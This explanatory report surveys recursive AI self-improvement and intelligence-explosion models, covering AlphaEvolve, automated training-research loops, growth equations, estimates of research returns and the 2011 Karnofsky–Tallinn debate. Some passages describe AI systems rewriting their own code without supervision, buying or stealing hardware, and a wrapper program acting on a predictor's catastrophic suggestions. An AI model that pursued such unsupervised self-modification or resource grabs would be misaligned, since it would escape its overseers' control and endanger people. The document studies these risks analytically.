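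One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles that the hardware can handle efficiently. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tiles from measured running times alone, with no description of the hardware. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

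The overall saving was much smaller than the kernel's speed-up because the kernel took up little of the training time. A 23% speed-up cuts a kernel's running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. If that saved 1% overall, the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. A system that improves one of its parts therefore soon has to improve others to make further gains.

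The 1% saving in training time is the result that matters for the feedback loop. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of that size. Like the compiler that optimises itself, the faster kernel only does the same work sooner. The benefit in labour may have been larger, since Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

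AlphaEvolve improved code for training the models it runs on, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. That is different from a system rewriting itself, so the title of VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* is slightly misleading. Most of AlphaEvolve's successes had no connection to its own workings. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

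These are impressive results for an optimiser, and the system got them without editing itself, though it did have human help. Google DeepMind said that setting up most of the mathematical experiments took hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to steer the system towards valid solutions.

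### Automated experiments on small models

Editing training code comes closer to the change Yudkowsky had in mind, and by 2026 several groups had automated it on a small scale. Many followed autoresearch, a design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves.

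These loops do find improvements. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports gains on all three of its starting recipes without human intervention during the search. The agents combined and transferred known techniques, but proposed nothing as new as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), an agent formed hypotheses, tested them and remembered its failures, like a careful junior researcher. In one phase, it built on earlier successes with shrinking the model, then tried many combinations of settings such as batch size and weight decay.

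*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its agent outperformed human experts at training a small model on a single chip and was still improving after a week. It also offers a proof that the search converges on the best score among the configurations it can reach. Improvement would therefore stop at that score unless somebody enlarged the set of configurations.

Good changes also seem to get harder to recognise. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) asked a language model to pick the better of two proposed changes, only one of which had improved the result. It was right 79.5% of the time on pairs where its repeated judgements agreed. But on a larger set of pairs, this ability weakened substantially for changes from late in a run. One would expect this if the obvious improvements are found first and many of the remaining changes look equally plausible. Ji and Ding got better final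 results from the same number of training runs by having the agent first compare several ideas and consult a record of similar attempts.

The gains also may not apply outside the experiment. A smaller network can process more text in five minutes, so shrinking the model may help in a five-minute run but hurt in one that lasts months. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) partly tests whether gains carry over. Its agents try to improve a network of about 124 million weights on one collection of web text. The researchers then check the result once on Wikipedia articles that no part of the loop has used, where a real improvement should still appear. This doesn't test whether the improvement would hold in a network thousands of times larger.

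### How much better the optimisers became

The best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine got better results than the starting agent, but they were also more expensive to run, since making several attempts at each task takes more computing. The extra spending can't explain the whole gain, because some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. But at equal cost per task, the gain would probably be smaller than 30 points.

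Tests with other models suggest that the edits removed particular obstacles to a model's work, so how much they helped depended on whether the model faced such an obstacle. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The starting scaffold had scored 20.0% with the older Claude 3.5, so it was apparently preventing the better model from using its abilities. On Polyglot, the system had evolved its scaffold with a model called o3-mini. With Claude 3.7, that scaffold raised the score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, and the gain with Claude 3.5 was just as small.

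This kind of improvement should run out once the scaffold lets the model do nearly everything it is capable of. The close match with OpenHands fits that explanation, although 80 rounds are too few to establish a ceiling. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that if the model and the feedback stay fixed, a program that never changes could simulate everything the self-editing agent does, so editing can't make any new problem solvable in principle. This limit is very weak in practice, because the unchanging program might need a million years for something the edited one could do in an hour.

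A more direct test of the 2008 argument would have an agent improve the training code, train a new model with it, and hand the research over to that model, several times in a row. "Darwin Gödel Machine" considers this but leaves it for future work because training a model takes so much computing. The small-model loops do rewrite training code, but a network with 124 million weights is far too weak to take over the research, so the same large model keeps running the experiments however much the small one improves.

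## When improvement compounds and when it fades

None of the self-editing systems has completed the full loop, in which each AI does the research that produces the next one. If an AI did complete it, progress might speed up or slow down with each round. Most of the recent work on this question starts from one short equation.

### The growth exponent

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, and the left-hand side is how fast it is changing. The constant *k* sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the ratio *k* in the compiler example. The growth exponent *r* determines how much the pace increases as capability rises.

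At *r* = 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. It also has twice as far to go before it doubles again, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if *r* is below 1, each takes more. The exact factor is 2^(1 − *r*), which is about 0.87 at *r* = 1.2 and about 1.15 at *r* = 0.8. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest go like this:

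| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit within 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date (a vertical asymptote). Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The usual claim is that such a curve could fit well over a wide range of capability before some limit takes effect.

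The compiler could never become more than 25% faster, but at *r* = 0.8 capability has no ceiling. Progress fades only in the sense that each doubling takes longer than the last, and twenty doublings take a century. Capability would level off only if the equation included another term, such as one for a physical limit on chips.

The equation has no term for how the AI makes its improvements. An AI that rewrites itself and an AI that builds a successor follow the same curve if they gain the same amount in the same time.

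### Deriving the exponent from research

The economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress in 1995, and many models of AI research now build on it:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ represents crowding among researchers, who duplicate each other's work and need time to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). At β = 0.4, each doubling of *A* therefore lowers the growth rate by about 24% if the number of researchers stays the same.

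If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fades. Jones attributed continued exponential growth to technology supporting a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Tom Davidson and others assume an AI that does research as well as a person, and let *A* stand for its computational efficiency, or how much work it does per unit of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This gives *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the available computing power, and putting that into Jones's equation gives

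d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

When *C* is constant, this becomes the first equation, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, because the growing number of AI researchers then outweighs the difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives *r* = 1.2 and a β of 0.8 gives *r* = 0.8.

The notation varies between papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses *r* for the ratio λ/β instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives both forms and notes that they exceed 1 under the same condition. This report uses *r* for the growth exponent and calls λ/β the returns to research.

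The ratio of λ to β determines whether improvement compounds or fades, but not how fast. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, sets λ to 0.4 and β to 0.32 by default, while Chan and colleagues use 1.40 and 1.01. The ratios are similar, at 1.25 and 1.39, but the growth exponents are 1.08 and 1.39. Each doubling therefore takes 5% less time than the last with *GATE*'s values and 24% less with Chan and colleagues' values. If the first doubling took 12 months, growth would reach its asymptote after about 18 years with *GATE*'s values and about four years with Chan and colleagues'.

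### More researchers or better ones

The weakest step in this derivation is the one from efficiency to researchers. Ord points out that an AI that only becomes more efficient is not becoming more intelligent, so the result would be a "labour explosion". He treats this as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

But counting researchers this way assumes that enough mediocre ones can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption is wrong, extra copies are worth less than the equation implies and extra intelligence is worth more. This makes a model with only one kind of improvement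 hard to trust, but it doesn't make an explosion clearly more or less likely.

Measuring intelligence directly is also difficult because nobody knows what scale to use. Ord gives the example of computer chess, which has improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and progress on that measure is exponential. The growth exponent would be 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the more basic one. A vertical asymptote would appear on both scales, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

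### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked about returns more generally, covering both better minds and more of them. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. He distinguished three positions on how much more thinking it would gain.

The first is an "intelligence fizzle". For many tasks in computer science, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power, so the return on an amount of work *w* grows only as log(*w*). Suppose a million units of work produce an improvement worth log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 more units. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the return to log₁₀(1,000,006), which is less than three millionths above 6. In Yudkowsky's illustration, engineers can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann,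 but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and hiring people is cheaper.

In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly above break-even. The world economy is already full of intelligent agents reinvesting their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially. One AI would contribute very little compared with billions of people, so growth would speed up gradually as AIs took over more of the thinking. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

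An "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky uses the term, requires returns that are well above break-even and arrive quickly. They could arrive quickly because an AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal access to far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky defended this view mainly with the arguments about evolution and unchanging human brains that he had used against Hanson.

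The problem with scales weakens the fizzle argument. Performance that rises with the logarithm of computing power might still be enough for an intelligence explosion if each small step in performance made an AI a much better researcher. The combustion argument has a similar weakness, since past growth came from people whose brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter, and he called for each side to write down the returns it assumed as explicit curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

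His comparison with a nuclear chain reaction also includes the time each cycle takes, which the growth equation leaves out. The factor of 1.0006 comes from the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had produced the same factor on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

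### Generation time

Generation time is how long one pass through the improvement loop takes. Ord argues that it matters more than the AI's gain on each pass, at least for whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote.

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Suppose each new model takes 12 months and its capability is the square of the last one's. Starting from 10, capability would be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability would still be finite at any given date, because only a finite number of steps can happen before then. The same is true for even larger gains per step, as long as there is a minimum time between models.

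Growth like this is possible in continuous models too. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*), the logarithm of capability grows exponentially, so the number of digits in *A* doubles at regular intervals. Ord suggests that progress could follow this equation if there are *A* AI researchers and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this equation because it avoids infinities. Models that use only powers of *A* don't produce this kind of growth, because they go straight from exponential growth at *r* = 1 to an asymptote at any higher value.

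Capability that improves in steps can reach an asymptote, becoming infinite in a finite time, only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability has no upper limit. This could happen in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, where AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. But if the nth generation took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote however much the AI gained each time.

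Real generation times are unlikely to shrink to zero. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the first ten doublings take about 70 months, and infinitely many more follow in the next 23. If each training run took at least three months and doubled capability once, at most seven doublings would fit in those 23 months. Developers can partly get around this by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much these methods can help.

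Ord therefore expects any explosion to go through several phases. First, AI takes over more of the research, which shortens the generation time and makes growth faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth continues at a fast exponential rate if each generation improves by a constant percentage. Eventually capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

Self-rewriting could therefore help in a more specific way than its supporters usually claim, by greatly shortening the generation time, since an AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds or minutes. But Ord thinks repeatedly redesigning the scaffold around a fixed model would soon stop producing gains, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's results are consistent with this.

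As this report uses the term, an explosion doesn't require capability to reach infinity in finite time, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for that case. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year, without changing the shape of the curve.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past growth. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate, growth in the number of researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

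λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold, and research staff by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic rates is 1.07. The main evidence for efficiency growth is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This evidence alone would give a ratio of about 1.36, but it covers only a few openly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of how efficiently developers train models.

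Tadepalli also collects earlier results from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Estimate | Data | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of language models, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several fields | none given | 1–4 |
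| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend below it. The main exception is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models. Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71 for a third field they studied. Erdil and colleagues also looked at several fields with less data than chess, including reinforcement learning and programs that solve logical puzzles. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the median estimates for those fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. *GATE* takes about 1.25 as typical of Erdil and colleagues' estimates and allows for uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten in β.

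Chan and colleagues show what the higher estimates would imply. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, assume AI has fully automated AI research, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. Because each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, the curve goes to infinity after 4.5/0.24, or about 19 months. That is only two months after the tenfold speed-up, which is a good reason not to take the end of the curve literally.

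The average λ in this calculation is 1.40, which is odd because crowding should keep λ at or below 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 lowers the growth exponent to about 1.28 and lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of data or computing power.

Past data could mislead in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger computers. The transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. This would make the estimates too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most of the estimates ignore improvements made after the main training, which would make them too low. Researchers are also hard to count.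 Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

Tadepalli also tries to address the problem of better researchers by separating efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone doesn't produce an explosion because the tasks only people can do slow research down, and improving capability alone doesn't because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

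To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments.

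### Whether experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If better software provides a million extra researchers but no extra chips, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two must be used in fixed proportions and higher the more easily one can replace the other. Let *L* be research labour and *E* computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output is 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*). With computing power fixed, a hundred times as much labour raises output only from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. With an elasticity of 2, output is ((√*L* + √*E*)/2)², and the same increase in labour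 raises it to about 30.

In the first case, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so λ drops out of the growth exponent, which becomes 1 − β. Progress then fades regardless of what the returns to research were before. In the second case, labour dominates in the long run and the exponent returns to 1 + λ − β.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Tadepalli reports that their estimates range from the two being needed in fixed proportions to one easily substituting for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

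Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If a useful experiment takes 1% of a company's yearly computing power, the company can run only 100 a year, however many researchers it has. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves. A method that halves the computing power needed for an experiment also halves the computing power needed to train the final model, and if the company uses the savings to train a stronger model, the experiments have to grow to match.

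If small experiments are enough, the same efficiency gains allow more of them, so the bottleneck eases as software improves. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. AI researchers could also choose their experiments better, or favour ideas that need less testing. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an intelligent agent looks for ways around an obstacle, unlike the uranium in his reactor analogy, which does nothing about a rod that absorbs its neutrons.

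Companies' spending gives some support to the pessimists. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its proportional effect on output, so 10% more research labour would add only about 3% to research effort. If that share stayed constant, a loop that only added researchers would need returns to total research effort above 3 to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put those returns at about 1, and they doubt that today's loop sustains itself. But the share might change a lot once AI labour became cheap, rising if labour can replace computing power and falling if it can't.

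It is hard to tell from past data which of the two views is right, because the leading laboratories' staff and chips have both grown two- or threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

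Even if chips were a strict bottleneck, AI progress would continue, but its pace would depend on the chip supply, which has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. To improve faster, an AI would have to help produce more chips.

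## Routes to an explosion without self-rewriting

An AI that helped produce more chips would be part of a feedback loop even if nobody let it change its own code. Holden Karnofsky raised the general point in 2011, when people who worried about an intelligence explosion commonly pictured a program rewriting itself.

### A predictor that only reports

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the Singularity Institute, which worked on making self-improving AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, and they continued the argument by email for six weeks. They agreed to make the whole exchange public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

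In a phone call, Tallinn told Karnofsky that it becomes very hard to rule out harmful side effects once a system can inspect and rewrite its own source code. Karnofsky replied that this added another assumption, because to value the institute's work, a donor had to expect both a "hard takeoff", an overnight leap to superhuman AI, and that it would happen through a computer rewriting its own code. Tallinn agreed that it could happen in other ways. For example, scientists who had uploaded their minds to computers might use their new abilities to build an AI very quickly.

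Karnofsky didn't think anything so elaborate was necessary. Once people got computers to do arithmetic, the machines became vastly better at it than humans, practically overnight, just by running procedures that people already understood. If people learned well enough how to turn data into predictions, they could program that too. He compared the result to Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. His program would go through these steps:

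1. Work out from the user's request what the user wants.
2. Take each action on a list of possible actions.
3. Predict what would happen if somebody took it.
4. Score the predicted outcome by how well it fits the request.
5. Report the action with the highest score.

Only step 3 would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky expected researchers to do this by working out how humans predict things, then running the same method on better hardware with more data.

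The arithmetic example shows that a machine can overtake people suddenly with no feedback loop. But arithmetic had exact procedures that a child could follow, and nobody has one for predicting the world. Step 2 is also harder than it looks. A reader in the forum discussion *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* pointed out that a complex object has far too many possible designs to list. The program would need a very good way of searching for promising actions, so it would have to be a powerful optimiser as well as a predictor.

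### Tallinn's three cases

After a day's thought, Tallinn answered that any such predictor must fall into one of three cases:

- It can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Then it isn't really more powerful than its creators, and there is no takeoff.
- It can predict this better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. This is the classic self-improving AI.
- It could find improvements but doesn't make them.

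Tallinn first attributed the last case to protective mechanisms. Karnofsky asked why a program that only prints predictions would need any, and Tallinn conceded that it might have no drive to improve itself. He still thought the arrangement was unstable, because somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for what to do and then did it. The master program could request better code and install it, or it could query which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

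Karnofsky seems to have been wrong that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect the two. Developers now routinely build scaffolds, which turn a language model's text into actions and closely resemble Tallinn's master program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the scaffold let agents edit their own code.

Tallinn's first case is the weakest, because an AI could be far better than its creators at most things without being better at designing AI. Karnofsky could easily imagine a predictor that could cure every disease but couldn't find a change to its own method that it *knew* would help in every domain. Tallinn objected that this would be a narrow AI, since predicting a world full of intelligent agents seemed no easier to him than programming. He knew plenty of people, himself included, who were good at programming and bad at prediction. Karnofsky replied that programming wasn't the main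 difficulty, because the predictor would have to improve on a method that evolution had taken millions of years to find.

### Evolution's head start

A chess program can learn by trial and error because its developers can simulate the game perfectly. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could simulate the whole world well enough for an AI to learn general intelligence that way. Evolution had tested the human method of prediction in the real world over a very long time, and even a much greater intelligence might need a similar amount of testing to improve on it.

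Tallinn had several replies. Human cognition is recent in evolutionary terms, so it is probably far from the best possible. Evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials, in a body with many other functions. It selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking, which shows in our many biases. An AI would also have abilities that people lack, such as following extremely long chains of inference, so it would probably notice easy improvements that we miss.

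Karnofsky accepted the first two points but thought the others had less force against his predictor, which would already be a "pure" version of the human method without the distractions. He ultimately assigned substantial probability both to an AI being able to improve its own algorithm and to it being unable to, at least efficiently.

Later progress counts against part of Karnofsky's argument. He thought that building a general AI would take either trial and error in a perfect simulation of the world or a formal understanding of intelligence. Developers of language models had neither, and instead used human-written text and many small experiments on learning methods. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that improvements in these methods have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. So people can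 improve a learning method without repeating evolution. But Karnofsky's worry may still apply above the human level, where Genewein and colleagues see no established way to produce fast, reliable feedback on general intelligence. They warn that self-improvement could stall without such feedback.

### Powerful enough before it improves itself

Karnofsky also argued that self-improvement might come too late to matter. An AI that could write a better general intelligence algorithm could probably also design superweapons and new medicines. Its owner would want those first, and might be afraid to let the system modify itself at all. An unscrupulous owner with a week's lead over everyone else could use the unmodified AI to build an insurmountable advantage.

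This is a good argument about power, but it holds only if AI research is at least as hard as the other tasks. An AI might instead become good at AI research first, since laboratories have strong reasons to train it for that and can test much of the work automatically. Tallinn expected developers to use an early AI on their own project because software teams always need more programmers. That was a good prediction, given that Anthropic now attributes most of its code to Claude.

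Karnofsky said he would bet on developers asking a budding AI for ways to improve itself and then considering its suggestions. He was ruling out an AI that edits itself without supervision. But a team that adopts an AI's suggestions and then asks the improved AI for more is engaged in recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Tallinn wrote that "it might suffice" for an intelligence explosion if the AI programmed another AI.

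Tallinn and Karnofsky never agreed about the institute. According to Tallinn, Karnofsky needed to be at least 99% sure that the first general AI would be a predictor of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position. He thought narrower AI tools would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before any general AI existed. In his view, their remaining disagreement was mostly about how to handle uncertainty and how people would behave, not about computer science.

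### Building a successor

An AI that helps design a separate, better AI is clearly part of a loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this loop as potentially spread across AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, with each cycle's improvements adding to the capacity for the next. The loop closes when the new model is put to work on the next one. Staff at AI companies do this now, though an AI could do it if they gave it control of the computers. The old model stays unchanged, so the developers can go back to it if the new one is worse.

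A model can also help its successor by producing better training data. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the better moves straight away, which gave the next search a better starting point. People wrote the program that ran this loop, and the program's design stayed fixed while the play improved.

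Language models may be able to do something similar by using a lot of computing power to produce good answers and then training on them. But it is hard to tell which answers are good, because most questions have no test as reliable as the rules of chess, which determine who won. Naive training on a model's own output can make the model worse.

### Many copies, running fast

Suppose no AI ever becomes cleverer than a good human researcher, but a company can run a million copies of an AI that matches one. If the copies all work on cancer, there is no feedback loop. If they do AI research, the company can create one by replacing them with each better model they produce. If it never replaces them, their research still gives AI progress a large one-off boost, but without feedback. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, allow that even this could count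 as an explosion if the boost was big enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI systems that do research to bring very rapid change even without a software feedback loop. They argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, the world could get a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if growth in computing power stopped and algorithms improved more slowly than now. But this progress would be in technology generally, and could transform medicine and energy while the AI systems themselves stayed much the same.

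Whether many human-level AIs amount to a superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of them, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would together be a superintelligence. But Chalmers doesn't count greater speed as greater intelligence, and he treats a "speed explosion" as a separate event that could happen with or without an intelligence explosion.

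How much the copies could achieve is also uncertain. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), having a new insight is a serial process, so more copies don't help, while an AI that thinks a hundred times faster could do a year of such work in a few days. That seems too strict, because a thousand copies can follow different hunches and all benefit from the one that works. But if each insight depends on the one before, faster thinking will help much more than extra copies.

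### Chips and Forethought's three types

Recursive improvement can also happen through hardware, because more or better chips allow larger models and more copies of them. In an analysis published through the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the other programs around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that makes each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips and build the factories and mines needed to produce them.

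They expect AI to take over software first, since the work is entirely digital and AI companies can generate the data to train for it. Chip research comes later because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and experiments need physical equipment. Production comes last because it needs capable robots. As the earlier loops would probably still be running when the later ones began, the result is three types of explosion:

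| Type | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a model | about 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Many months, to print new chips | about 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and chip production | Years, to build factories | about 90% | 10^23-fold |

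Effective compute means computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the calculations a task needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The last column is a guess at the room left before physical limits, assuming only energy captured on Earth is used. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and the percentages assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't interfere.

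The chances rise down the table because the loops add together. Suppose that doubling the research effort brings 0.7 doublings in software efficiency and 0.6 in chip performance. Neither loop could speed itself up alone, but together they give 1.3 doublings of effective compute for each doubling of effort, which is enough. (These are illustrative numbers. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research, not just the thinking, has brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar.)

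There is a strong case that an explosion could happen even if returns to software are weak. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software and chip technology are not enough to produce an explosion, but a full-stack explosion starts at roughly the 2020–2024 pace of progress and eventually becomes extremely fast. This scenario depends on robots and factories multiplying, and whether they could is a large part of the dispute about broad automation.

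None of the loops requires an AI to edit itself. An AI that designed chips could know nothing about its own code, since engineers and factories would make the chips and run better AI on them. An explosion without self-rewriting would be slower, though. Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff in minutes, hours or days now seems very unlikely, because even the software loop has to wait for new models to train. A slower explosion would probably also spread power more widely, because a full-stack explosion would need the cooperation of many companies and countries, whereas a software explosion could leave one company far ahead.

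### People scaling up a known method

People could also take AI far beyond human level by doing more of what they already do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. If people do the research and the money comes from investors, there is no loop from AI back to AI. (Once the AI's own earnings pay for the chips, there may be one.)

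Davidson and colleagues estimate that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At the trend of tenfold growth a year, each jump takes three years. Nobody knows how many such jumps separate a human-level AI from one far beyond us. Scaling might be enough for an explosion if only one is needed. Four would take twelve years, which is slow for an explosion, and the trend would probably end before then. Ten more years of tenfold growth would require spending to rise about 9,500-fold, which can't happen from today's level.

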